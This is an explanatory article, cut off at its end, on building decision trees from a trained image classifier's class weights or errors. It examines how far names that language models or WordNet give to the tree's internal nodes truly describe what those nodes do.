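# Language-model names for the nodes of a trained model's decision tree, and how far to trust them

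## How a trained classifier yields a tree of unnamed groups

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat, truck and ship. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that choose a class in one step, without first making a broader judgement such as "animal" or "vehicle". Researchers recover something like those broader judgements by arranging a trained network's classes in a decision tree. Each end point, or leaf, stands for one class. Each branching point, or internal node, stands for the group of all the leaves beneath it, and the internal node at the top, the root, covers the whole list.

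A calculation produces these groups without names, so anyone who wants to read the tree has to supply them. Some researchers now use a large language model for this, usually by giving it the names of the classes under a node and asking for a phrase that sums them up. The resulting name, such as "domesticated animals", reads like a fact about the classifier. Whether it is one depends on what the node does with an input, which depends on how the tree was built.

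### Classes as points in space

A neural network classifier can be divided into two parts. The backbone, which is every layer except the last, turns an input into a feature vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The last layer holds a weight vector of the same length for each class. For each class, it multiplies the feature vector and the weight vector entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product, is the class's score, or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

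A class's weight vector is thus the direction in feature space that produces a high score for that class. One can treat it as an embedding, a vector that assigns a thing a position so that distance can represent dissimilarity. If the weight vectors for dog and cat are close together, any feature vector that scores high for one will tend to score high for the other.

Most later work builds on the method that Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in *NBDT* (2020), short for neural-backed decision trees. In a companion article for general readers, *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), they observe that an ordinary last layer is already a trivial tree. It has a root with one leaf per class directly below, and it sends the input to the leaf with the largest inner product. A deeper tree uses the same operation but adds groups of classes between the root and the leaves.

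### Building the tree

Every class vector is first scaled to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Agglomerative clustering then joins the two closest vectors into a group and repeats this, treating each group as one item, until all the classes are under a single root. With K classes this takes K − 1 merges, each of which creates one internal node. A classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, therefore yields 999 internal nodes, which helps explain why people want to automate the naming.

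Once groups exist, the procedure needs a rule for the distance between them. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (Palumbo, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2024) lists the common choices: the smallest distance between any two members (single linkage), the largest (complete linkage) or the average. Another rule, Ward's linkage, joins the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (Kang and Lin, 2021) reports that the neural-backed trees use Ward's linkage. The choice of rule can change which groups a large tree contains, and so which groups need names.

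Each internal node then gets its own vector, the plain average of the weight vectors of all leaves beneath it. Wan and colleagues call the finished tree an induced hierarchy because it is built from the trained network's weights.

Wan and colleagues compared the induced hierarchy with two established alternatives. The first was a tree taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. WordNet puts a bird nearer to a cat than to a plane, although birds and planes share a background of sky in photographs. The second was a tree grown from the training data by choosing the splits that best separate the classes, a method they found prone to overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet18 network reached 77.09% accuracy with the induced hierarchy, 74.08% with the WordNet tree and 64.45% with a tree grown from the data. The nodes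 of the induced hierarchy can be harder to name, however, because a tree that follows visual similarity may group things for which English has no ready noun. Wan and colleagues found nodes in their CIFAR-100 tree whose members seemed to share a cylindrical shape or a blue background.

### Routing an input

Routing is the choice of child that a node makes for a given input. The node takes the inner product of the feature vector with the vector of each of its children and applies softmax to the results. For a node with children a and b, whose vectors are n(a) and n(b), and an input with feature vector x, the probability of going to a is

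exp(n(a)·x) / [exp(n(a)·x) + exp(n(b)·x)].

There are two ways to get from these probabilities to a class. Hard routing starts at the root and moves to the more probable child at each node until it reaches a leaf. Soft routing computes the probabilities at every node, multiplies them along the path from the root to each leaf, and predicts the leaf with the largest product.

Hard and soft routing can disagree. Suppose the root gives its left child a probability of 0.55 and its right child 0.45, the left child splits evenly between its two leaves, and the right child gives one of its leaves 0.95. Hard routing goes left and can then reach only the left-hand leaves. Soft routing gives each of those leaves 0.275 and the strong leaf on the right about 0.43, so it predicts the right-hand leaf. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, this tolerance for early mistakes helped when there were many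 classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a tree on a WideResNet network scored 67.72% with soft routing and 64.39% with hard routing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, both scored 97.55%. Soft routing also makes a path harder to interpret, because the predicted class can lie under a child that the root ranked second. That child's name then describes a choice the root alone would not have made.

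The vectors of the internal nodes contain only information already in the last layer. The inner product of an input with an average of vectors equals the average of the inner products, so a node's score is the mean of its leaves' scores. The published implementation computes it that way, from the network's ordinary output. No component of the network corresponds to the node "dog or cat"; the network produces separate scores for dog and cat, which the tree method then averages.

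Ordinary training separates the class vectors from one another but does not directly optimise the averages. Once they have the tree, Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further or retrain it from scratch. To the usual loss, which penalises wrong predictions by the last layer, they add a tree supervision loss, which penalises wrong predictions by soft routing. The weight on this second loss starts at zero and rises during training, to 0.5 in the CIFAR experiments, because adding it early slows learning while the class vectors are still close to noise. The network that runs the tree therefore has different weights from the network used to build it.

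### Four classes worked through

An invented example with only two numbers per vector shows the whole procedure. The network has four classes, and its backbone has turned a photograph into the feature vector (0.8, 0.3).

| Class | Weight vector | Scaled to length 1 | Score for the input | Path probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.981, 0.196) | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| cat | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.81 | 0.30 |
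| truck | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.100, 0.995) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ship | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.217, 0.976) | 0.43 | 0.20 |

After scaling, truck and ship are 0.119 apart, dog and cat are 0.124 apart, and every other pair is at least 0.98 apart. The first merge therefore joins truck and ship, the second joins dog and cat, and the third joins the two resulting groups under the root. Before scaling, the distance between truck and ship equals the distance between dog and cat, so scaling determines which pair merges first.

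The node vectors are averages of the unscaled weights. The node over dog and cat gets (0.95, 0.25), and the node over truck and ship gets (0.15, 0.95). At the root, the input's inner product with the dog and cat node is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.835, and its inner product with the truck and ship node is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.405. Softmax turns these scores into about 0.61 and 0.39, so hard routing goes to the dog and cat node. There, dog scores 0.86 and cat 0.81, which gives dog a probability of about 0.51, and routing ends at dog.

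Soft routing instead multiplies the probabilities along each path. Dog receives 0.61 × 0.51, or about 0.31, and the last column gives the values for the other three classes. The four values add up to 1. Soft routing also predicts dog, but by just over one percentage point over cat. The tree gives the left-hand node a much higher probability than it gives any single class, and intermediate results like this make such trees attractive as explanations.

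### How the tree depends on the network and the recipe

Different networks give different trees, even for the same classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and the WideResNet of Wan and colleagues, with 97.62% accuracy, produced a tree that splits at the root into exactly those two groups. ResNet10, a smaller network with 93.64% accuracy, produced a tree in which frog, cat and airplane share a node. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to more accurate networks arranging their class vectors in a visually sounder way, so that interpretability rises with accuracy. Two networks and one dataset are weak evidence for such a general claim. They also assume that the odd group is a defect. If ResNet10's weight vectors for frog, cat and airplane do lie close together, the tree is correct to group them, and a tidier tree would hide their similarity.

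Kang and Lin's evidence complicates the explanation further. They ignore the weights and use only a classifier's mistakes, taken from a confusion matrix that counts how many inputs of each class the model misclassified as each other class. They convert the counts into rates, then average the two rates for each pair of classes (dogs misclassified as cats and cats misclassified as dogs) to get a single similarity score. Their algorithm merges two classes unless either is more similar to a third class by more than an adjustable threshold.

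The threshold allows a node to have more than two children. In the paper's example, which has six numbered classes, the similarities among classes 2, 3 and 4 are 0.075, 0.075 and 0.08. The differences fall within the threshold of 0.011, so all three classes go under one node. Class 0 is about equally close to class 1 (0.11) and class 5 (0.105), but classes 1 and 5 hardly resemble each other. A strict tree allows each class only one parent, so it pairs class 0 with class 1. A looser variant of the algorithm lets class 0 appear under two parents, as a cat might belong with tigers and also, as a pet, with dogs.

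For ResNet10, the network with the odd tree, this method gave a sensible tree with frog next to bird, identical to the one built from the weights of the more accurate WideResNet. For WideResNet itself, the tree built from its mistakes differed from the one built from its weights, because it set the frog apart from the other animals. Both networks' groups therefore depended on whether the tree was built from weights or from mistakes, and the oddity of the ResNet10 tree may have as much to do with reading similarity off the weights as with the network's lower accuracy. Kang and Lin are reassured by how closely their trees resemble WordNet. The resemblance makes a tree easy to name, but it is weak evidence about the classifier, which was not trained on WordNet.

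A confusion matrix is useful when a model's weights are private, and it works for sound and text as well as images. The same algorithm, applied to a classifier of texts in six languages, put German and English in one group and Spanish, French, Portuguese and Italian in the other. But a very accurate model makes few mistakes, and a class it never confuses with another ends up alone under the root. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by using the model's scores on every input, including those it classifies correctly. Their algorithm picks the group with the lowest total confidence, excludes that group's classes from the model's options, and measures where the probability goes. If images previously classified as dog now go mostly to cat, the algorithm merges dog and cat. This takes a few minutes on one processor core for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

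A tree can also be built from average image embeddings. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) use CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in a common space, and average the embeddings of all training images in each class. They cluster these averages with Ward's linkage, then prune the tree by removing nodes where two groups merged at a very short distance and attaching each removed node's children to its parent. In their controlled comparisons, they pruned until four internal nodes were left, even for 200 bird species. The choice of pruning threshold therefore determines which groups remain to be named and how broad they are.

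Wang and Paschke also built trees from class weights and from random vectors, and used each tree as the structure of a classifier whose nodes decide by a few described visual traits. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 92.26% with the tree built from image embeddings, 91.00% with the weight tree and 90.82% with the random tree. On the bird images, the weight tree scored slightly higher than the embedding tree, 66.24% to 65.79%, and the random tree scored 60.44%. Since a tree with meaningless groups came within 1.5 points of the best result on CIFAR-10, high accuracy does not show that a tree's groups are meaningful, and still less that a name for one of them would be true.

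A tree-like structure can also group inputs instead of classes, as in *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025). The method records a network's activations, the numbers its layers output, at several layers. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters with k-means, which assigns every item to the nearest of a preset number of centres. Each input then becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1. With four layers of an ImageNet classifier and 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, 800,000 sequences are possible, of which 28,712 occurred. These paths branch as a tree does, but they can also rejoin. In a model that classifies hair colour, the paths 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2 both end in "blond" and differ only at the first layer, where one cluster contains portraits in warm, earthy tones and the other contains portraits against stark black or white. Such clusters have no list of classes beneath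 them, so whoever names them has to look at the images.

### What comes out

For the four-class example, the complete output is a nested list, {{dog, cat}, {truck, ship}}, a vector for each group, and a set of probabilities for any given photograph. The demonstration program of Wan and colleagues adds group names from a separate look-up in WordNet. For a picture of a cat it shows "animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%), cat (99.86%)", where the percentages come from routing and the first three words from WordNet. Wang and Paschke likewise finish the tree before they ask a language model for names, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler note that their paths exist whether or not a language model describes them.

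Some uses of the tree don't require names for its groups. *HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) builds a tree the same way, by agglomerative clustering of scaled class weights, and uses its groups as training targets, with broad groups for the early layers of a network and finer ones for the later layers. This training requires only a record of which classes belong to which group. A human reader also wants to know what the members of a group have in common as far as the network is concerned, and neither the nested list nor the vectors and probabilities provide that description.

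## What a node's name asserts about the model

A name such as "animal" is a hypothesis about what the node separates. Wan and colleagues call the nouns they look up in WordNet hypotheses because clustering class weights does not force a node to separate classes by foreground object. A node may instead separate underwater scenes from scenes on land, whatever objects they contain.

The weakest form of the hypothesis is the membership claim, that every leaf under the node has the property. Anyone can check this with the list of leaves and a dictionary. The routing claim is that the tree sends any photograph of something with the property to this node, even if that kind of thing was absent from the training data. Checking this requires photographs and access to the network. The response claim adds that the property itself raises the node's score, rather than something that usually accompanies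 it. Checking this requires photographs that show the property without its usual companions, or the companions without the property.

### Names that fit the leaves

Wang and Paschke follow a photograph of a cat through their tree for CIFAR-10. The root separates "Animal" from "Vehicle", and the next step leads to a node that a language model named "Domesticated" based on the class names beneath it. They describe this step as ruling out frogs, birds and deer, which leaves cat, dog and horse among the six animal classes. The name's claim about which classes are under the node is therefore true. "Domesticated" also fits better than "mammal", which would include deer.

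But domestication is part of a species' history with people, and a photograph does not show it. A wolf looks like a dog, so a network that works from pixels would probably send it to this node, although wolves are wild. A hen is domesticated but would probably go with the birds. If so, the routing claim is wrong about both animals. The traits that counted most for the cat at this step included "whisker pads" and "pointed ears", which wildcats also have.

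A node could still track domestication indirectly, through collars, saddles, sofas and fences. Most domestic animals would then reach the node and most wild ones would not, so the routing claim would roughly hold but the response claim would be false. A wolf in a living room would show this by reaching the node even though it is wild.

Wang and Paschke report a case of correct routing for the wrong reasons. The root correctly routed a picture of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk to "Personal Actions and Instrument Play", with a probability of 98.85%. The highest-weighted traits included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". The picture contains neither, and Wang and Paschke suspect that the cleaning tool came from the word "clean" in the class name.

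Replacing the traits at every node with random phrases from an English dictionary lowered the CIFAR-10 tree's accuracy from 91.59% with 60 chosen traits to 76.46% with 60 random phrases. With 512 random phrases, accuracy reached 90.39%. Each phrase supplies a direction in CLIP's space, and enough directions preserve most of the information in an image embedding, whatever the phrases mean. Good routing is therefore weak evidence that the words attached to a node describe what it responds to.

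Some nodes group classes that are not the same kind of object. Wan and colleagues mention pencil and wire, which share a shape, and fish and boat, which share a setting. In WordNet, the nearest noun above both fish and boat is something as broad as "object". That name satisfies the membership claim but is useless, because it also fits the classes elsewhere in the tree. "Cylindrical" for the first pair and "aquatic" for the second are better hypotheses, but each has a rival name, one that fits the same leaves and predicts different routing for some inputs.

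| Leaves | Name | Rival name | Input that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, horse | domesticated | shaped like a cat, dog or horse | a wolf |
| pencil, wire | cylindrical | long and thin | a ruler |
| fish, boat | aquatic | seen against water | a boat on a trailer |

The class names alone are not enough to decide whether any row of this table is true. "Cylindrical" names something a photograph can show, so its response claim could be true. "Aquatic" is harder to judge. A node that responds only to visible water would also respond to photographs of jellyfish and ferries, so the name would pass a test on new classes unless the test included a photograph without water, such as one of a fish on a plate.

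### A name depends on the node's sibling

A node competes with its siblings for each input, so its name is incomplete without them. For two children a and b, the routing formula simplifies to

1 / [1 + exp(−(n(a) − n(b))·x)].

Only the difference between the two vectors affects the probabilities. In the four-class example, the difference at the root is (0.95, 0.25) − (0.15, 0.95) = (0.80, −0.70). Its inner product with the photograph's feature vector, (0.8, 0.3), is 0.43, which gives the dog and cat node its probability of 0.61.

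If the dog and cat node had a different sibling, the difference between the two nodes would change, but the node's own leaves, and any name based on them alone, would stay the same. "Animal" might describe what sends an input to dog and cat when the sibling holds truck and ship, while "furry" might describe it when the sibling holds frog and bird. The full hypothesis is a contrast, such as "animal rather than vehicle", and Wan and colleagues state it that way when they test a node on unseen classes.

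A node also has no way to reject an input that fits neither of its children. The children's probabilities add up to 1, so hard routing sends even a photograph of a teapot to either "animal" or "vehicle". Reaching "animal" therefore doesn't establish that an input shows an animal, unless the input is known to belong under one of the two children.

### Plausible and faithful names

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible node name sounds right to a reader who sees the classes under the node, while a faithful one correctly describes what the node does with inputs. The name "domesticated" is plausible if the membership claim holds, but it is faithful only if the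 routing claim holds and, on a strict reading, the response claim does too.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness closely resembles node naming. A separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote, then produces explanations of a model's decisions. Its training rewards sentences that resemble those examples but doesn't require them to reflect the model's computation. A naming model that receives only class names has even less information, because its input includes none of the classifier's decisions.

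Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an interpretation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. They also reject human-provided correct answers as the standard, because those reflect what the model ought to do. This rules out checking a node's name by asking readers whether it fits or by comparing it with WordNet.

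Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines faithfulness in a way that suits the response claim. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the concepts it implies were influential match those that were. Matton estimates a concept's actual influence by having a language model alter that concept in the input and measuring the effect on the answer. The study examined language models' explanations of their own answers, and on medical questions some of these explanations misstated which evidence had mattered. The name "domesticated" also implies that a concept is influential, and it is unfaithful in this sense if changing that concept has no effect on routing.

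Any interpretation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness assessed by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of the input space. A name could be reliable for ordinary photographs of animals and unreliable for drawings of them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

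### Whether the model decides through the tree

A node's name describes the classifier only if the classifier makes the choice at that node. An ordinary network picks a class in one step, so it never makes that choice.

Some models do predict through their tree. Wang and Paschke's model produces its output by soft routing through the tree, with a learned correction for each class, so the tree and the model cannot give different predictions. But the tree covers only the last step, after a large image network has turned the photograph into an embedding. The node names don't describe what happens inside that network. The weightlifter example shows why the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" itself needs testing, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out.

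Other trees are summaries that someone builds after training, and the network does not use them to make predictions. The relevant measure for these trees is fidelity, the share of inputs for which the tree gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct.

The results of Wan and colleagues put an upper limit on how often one such tree agrees with its network. Their ResNet18 classified 75.92% of CIFAR-100 photographs correctly. Run as a tree, without any training for that purpose, it scored 61.93% with soft routing and 57.63% with hard routing. The soft tree's score was 13.99 percentage points lower than the network's, so the two gave different answers for at least that share of photographs. The fall was larger on TinyImageNet, from 64.13% to 45.51%, and smaller on CIFAR-10, from 94.97% to 94.38%.

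Averaging can cause such disagreements. Suppose one node has leaves with scores of 10 and 0, and its sibling has two leaves with scores of 6. The network picks the class with 10. The nodes' scores are the averages, 5 and 6, so hard routing goes to the sibling. Soft routing also fails, giving the class with 10 a probability of about 0.27 and each class with 6 about 0.37.

The tree supervision loss corrects this by changing the network. For each training photograph, the total loss is

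β × (−log p(true class, network)) + ω × (−log p(true class, tree)),

where the first probability comes from the ordinary last layer and the second from soft routing. A path probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per node. In the four-class example, if the true class is dog, the tree's part of the loss is 0.50 for the choice at the root plus 0.67 for the choice between dog and cat, or 1.17. Training can lower it by making the correct choice more probable at either node. The root contributes a term for every photograph, whereas a lower node contributes only for photographs of the classes beneath it, so the loss puts most weight on the broad choices.

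The CIFAR-100 tree reached 77.09% accuracy when ω rose and β fell during training, compared with 74.92% when the weight on the tree's part stayed constant. Retraining also improved the network's accuracy when it predicted in the ordinary way, from 75.92% to 76.96%.

A name on the more accurate tree may therefore be faithful to the retrained network but reveal little about the original one. For example, a hospital trying to understand a classifier it already uses would instead learn about the retrained version.

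### Why a tree can be accurate and its groups arbitrary

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes neural collapse, a pattern that can emerge late in training, when a network makes almost no mistakes on its training data. The class vectors spread out until every pair forms the same angle. With four class vectors scaled to length 1, every pair would be 1.63 apart, so the distances would give no basis for joining dog with cat before dog with truck. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares full collapse to a confusion matrix without errors, which doesn't show which classes belong together.

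Yet any tree would route the training photographs correctly in this state. After scaling, a photograph of a dog scores 1 for dog and −1/3 for each of the other three classes. If the tree groups the classes in pairs, the node that contains dog has an average score of 1/3 and the other node has −1/3, whether dog is paired with cat, truck or ship. The same holds for larger trees.

Real networks may only approach this state, and the sensible trees that Wan and colleagues obtained suggest that some grouping survives in the weights. But their view that more accurate networks produce more meaningful trees cannot always hold, because prolonged training can erase the differences in distance that the tree depends on.

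### How much of a network a summary can keep

Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure the fidelity of their cluster paths with "decision-alignment faithfulness". They turn each path into a row of zeros and ones. With three clusters per layer, the path 0→2→1 becomes 100 001 010. They then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output from these rows. Decision-alignment faithfulness is the share of inputs on which the forest and the network agree.

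The method was applied to a network that sorts portraits into five hair classes, using four layers with five clusters each. The final layer's clusters alone reproduced 71% of the network's outputs, and the full path reproduced 81%. Increasing the final layer to 10 clusters gave 88%, and 15 gave about 90%, after which the gains levelled off. Going from 5 to 15 clusters also raised the number of possible paths from 625 to 1,875, which made the summary harder to read.

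The final layer's exact scores determine the network's output, so the 71% figure reflects the information lost when five clusters replace those scores. The measure can also overstate how well a summary describes the network. Always guessing the most common output would produce some agreement, and the forest can rely on any pattern that predicts the output, even one the network does not use. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations without causal guarantees.

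Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that even 90% agreement with the model is too little to trust, because a user cannot tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong. Closer agreement still wouldn't show why the model makes its predictions. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but do not use race directly. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin discusses, so a summary could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race that the original model never applies. Rudin would call it a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

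*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) looked for this problem in 24 tabular datasets. The study paired models that made identical predictions and ranked their input features by SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. In 35.4% of pairs, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The rankings disagreed most between different types of model, such as tree-based and linear ones. SHAP values depend only on how a model's output changes with its inputs, so these models must have differed in the strength of their scores or on inputs outside the data. Similarly, two different names for a node can both fit every test photograph but imply different predictions for a new one.

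Looking inside the network may not show which name is correct either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several parts of a network can each reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single part can have several valid interpretations. Evidence can rule out other names for a node without proving that the remaining one is the only correct description.

### A correct name on an inaccurate tree

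If a tree agrees with its network on 85% of inputs, and a name correctly predicts the tree's routing on 95%, then both are true for between 80% and 85% of inputs. Even a perfect name could not raise this above 85%, because the tree disagrees with the network on the other 15%.

That calculation counts agreement on the final class, so it can understate the value of a name near the root. If the network predicts dog and the tree predicts cat, they still agree on "animal". In the CIFAR-10 tree that Wan and colleagues used for their user surveys, about 37% of errors occurred at the last choice between two leaves, after every earlier node had chosen correctly. A fairer measure would count, at each node, how often the network's predicted class lies under the child the node chose.

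If "animal" scored 98% on that measure and the name were correct, we could say that when a photograph shows an animal, the network nearly always predicts an animal class. This would not show that the network recognises an animal first and then works out which one.

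## Writing names from the classes under a node

The simplest way to name a node uses only the names of its leaves and a reference work. Wan and colleagues used WordNet. For each node, their method finds the broader nouns that all the leaves share and takes the most specific. In their example, dog and cat share "mammal" and "living thing", and the node becomes "mammal". (WordNet also has "carnivore" below "mammal", so an actual look-up returns that.)

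A name found this way satisfies the membership claim by construction, as long as the program uses the right sense of each class name. But one unrelated class under the node can make the name as vague as the one for fish and boat. In the ResNet10 tree, frog and cat alone would give "vertebrate", but airplane is under the same node, so the name has to be broad enough to cover it too.

Naming a node after an attribute or setting fails for another reason. WordNet links a noun to a broader one only if the first is a kind of the second, so no link leads from pencil to "cylindrical" or from fish to "aquatic". Wan and colleagues left better naming methods to later work.

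### Searching for the nearest concept

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, widened the vocabulary for node names and used the model's own embeddings to choose from it. They use CLIP to embed each class as a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", cluster the embeddings, and represent each internal node by the average embedding of its leaves.

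The method takes candidate names from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge that records relations between words. For every leaf, it collects the concepts that ConceptNet links to the leaf as a category, part, whole, material or property. It then pools the candidates for all the leaves under a node and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the node's average. For cat and dog, the pool can include "indoor" as well as "mammal", so a node that groups classes by setting can get the name of a setting. Two models with identical groups can also get different names, whereas a WordNet look-up would give them the same names.

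However, a candidate name needs a link to only one of the leaves, so it is no longer guaranteed to cover every class under the node. A small CLIP model produced a CIFAR-10 tree that separates "vehicle" first and "meat" soon after. Keser and colleagues also found that CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so the word nearest to an average of class names may not be the word nearest to the photographs.

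*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor method that takes candidate names from WordNet and gives each node a different one. It assigns all the names at once, choosing the combination with the smallest total distance between names and nodes. Suppose "animal" lies 0.20 from node A and 0.21 from node B, while "mammal" lies 0.25 from A and 0.35 from B. "Animal" is the closest name to both nodes, but only one can have it. Naming A "animal" and B "mammal" gives a total distance of 0.55, while the reverse gives 0.46, so A becomes "mammal" and B becomes "animal". A node's name can therefore depend on a node in a distant part of the tree.

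The search also has to return a name for every node. In one CIFAR-10 tree built from image embeddings, the node above the bird and deer classes was named "avifaunal", an adjective for the bird life of a region, which does not cover deer.

Keser and colleagues also made an early attempt, asking GPT-4 for a broader class above each set of siblings in the CIFAR-10 tree of Wan and colleagues, working upwards. They then put these names in front of the class name in CLIP's text, as in "animal, pet, cat", and measured how well CLIP matched photographs to classes. For the largest CLIP model they tried, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.54 with GPT-4's names and to 0.52 with names from WordNet. CLIP misclassified most of the classes whose ancestors had technical names, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate".

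They attribute the fall to a conflict between CLIP's knowledge and the hierarchies they supplied. The fall is weak evidence about the names, because the tree came from a different network and a string of zoological terms doesn't look much like the image captions CLIP was trained on.

### Asking a language model

A language model has no fixed list of candidates. It can return "cylindrical" as easily as "mammal", and it needs no database entry that connects the word to the leaves. Wang and Paschke use one as follows, once they have finished building and pruning the tree:

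1. Start at the root and visit the internal nodes level by level, an order known as breadth-first.
2. At each node, collect the names of the leaves in its subtree.
3. Ask GPT-4.1, or an alternative such as DeepSeek, to summarise each group with concise, mutually exclusive names in JSON, a text format that programs can read.
4. Try again, up to five times by default, if the program cannot parse the reply.
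5. Attach the names to the node's immediate children.

A single request at the root of the CIFAR-10 tree produces both "Animal" and "Vehicle". Because one reply names all of a node's children, the naming model can choose names that contrast. This suits a node that routes by comparing its children.

The stated checks mostly concern format. The program confirms that the reply is valid JSON, and the retries apply when parsing fails. A reply that swapped "Animal" and "Vehicle" would still be valid JSON. Wang and Paschke also mention a check for "semantic consistency" but give no criterion for it. They suggest manual review too, but for deciding whether the underlying image model suits the subject area.

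Their experiments measure classification accuracy, the number of traits behind each prediction, and the effect of different trees and ways of selecting traits. They report no test of the node names. Classification accuracy does not test the names either, because routing does not use them.

One of the paper's illustrations contains an error. The path for a photograph of a belted kingfisher goes through "Songbirds & Passerines", but kingfishers are not in the passerine order, which includes the songbirds, so the name is wrong even as a claim about which classes are under the node.

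### How a wrong name can spread

Names can also affect a later stage of the same system, in which Wang and Paschke have a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, write the visual traits for each class. Each request contains training photographs of the class, its name, its sibling classes, the traits already found and its "parent-chain". They do not define the chain, but it almost certainly consists of node names, because the ancestors already have names by then and no other description in words. The request also specifies how many traits should be consistent with the parents and how many should distinguish the class from its siblings.

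For the kingfisher, the chain would include "Songbirds & Passerines", and GPT-4.1-mini would have to supply traits that fit a songbird. Each internal node then pools the traits of all the leaves beneath it. A filter removes near-duplicates and any trait that contains a class name, but not traits that repeat a node name.

Such traits do appear. When the model routes a photograph of a painted bunting from the root to "Songbirds & Passerines", the traits with the most weight include "songbird vocal sac presence" and "songbird wing feather pattern". "Vocal sac" also appears on the kingfisher's path. We would expect this if the node name had shaped the traits, but it isn't proof, since a language model describing bird species might write "songbird" unprompted. Generating the traits again without the parent-chain would help show whether the name shaped them.

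A later step keeps the traits that best predict the classes, so it could discard some that a bad name introduced. But a phrase can help with routing even if it isn't true of the picture, as the experiment with random dictionary phrases showed. The main accuracy comparisons used an older list of traits, so node names could not have affected them. Wang and Paschke used the newly written traits for the illustrated decision paths, which a reader would consult as an explanation.

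### Naming from the top or from the bottom

The order of naming matters only if one name influences another. In Wang and Paschke's procedure, each naming request uses the leaf names, so a mistake at the top does not change the evidence for the names below it. Other systems use a node's name when naming the nodes below or above it, so a mistake in one name can lead to mistakes in others.

*Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) gives its naming model a cluster of scientific papers and the name of the parent category. The model must return a name of two to five words that belongs strictly to that category. If the parent's name is wrong, an accurate name for the cluster may break this rule. The naming model also decides whether to divide the cluster further. In a classifier's tree, following that decision would replace the classifier's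 own grouping with the language model's, but the decision could still be a useful warning that one name covers several themes.

*Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) organises complaints from about 600,000 reviews into a tree and names its nodes from the bottom up. The lowest groups contain phrases from the reviews and start without names. A language model, Qwen3-235B, names them one at a time, and each request includes the names already given to sibling groups. The model names a higher node only after all of that node's children have names. That request contains the names of the node's children and siblings, and the path of ancestors that already have names.

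The researchers' bottom-up process can supply named ancestors because it started from an expert taxonomy with 20 top-level categories, such as "Data Sharing", and grew new branches beneath it. A classifier's tree usually has no existing taxonomy to start from, so if someone named it strictly from the bottom, the ancestor path would be empty at every node.

Naming the nodes from the bottom up keeps requests short, because the request for the root of a 1,000-class tree contains only the names of its children instead of 1,000 class names. But a higher node then gets its name from summaries, which leave things out. For the lowest groups, Fereidouni and colleagues tell the model to prioritise the dominant theme even if some phrases do not fit. Suppose a node over cat, dog and frog became "pets" under that rule, and its sibling over deer and horse became "hoofed animals". A model given only those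 two names might call their parent "mammals", which is wrong for the frog, because the name "pets" had already left out the frog. A request with all five class names would have included it.

Fereidouni and colleagues evaluated their names with GPT-4o as the judge. One score measures how often a child is a more specific topic than its parent, and their tree scored 0.72 out of 1. The prompt requires this relation, so an instruction in a prompt does not guarantee the result. The relation is also hard to judge. Two people who rated a sample of 100 pairs agreed on 66% of them, and GPT-4o agreed with one person on 74% and with the other on 72%. The score compares names only with other names, so a tree could do well on it even if the names misdescribed the reviews.

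In *TaxCE* (2026), the language model both forms and names the top-level groups. Its instructions require categories that do not overlap and together cover every topic, which a model can achieve if it is free to move topics between groups. A classifier's tree is fixed, and its groups may not have clean boundaries in English. If a node holds frog, cat and airplane while its sibling holds dog and truck, asking for short, mutually exclusive names encourages the naming model to invent a contrast.

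### Changing what the naming model sees

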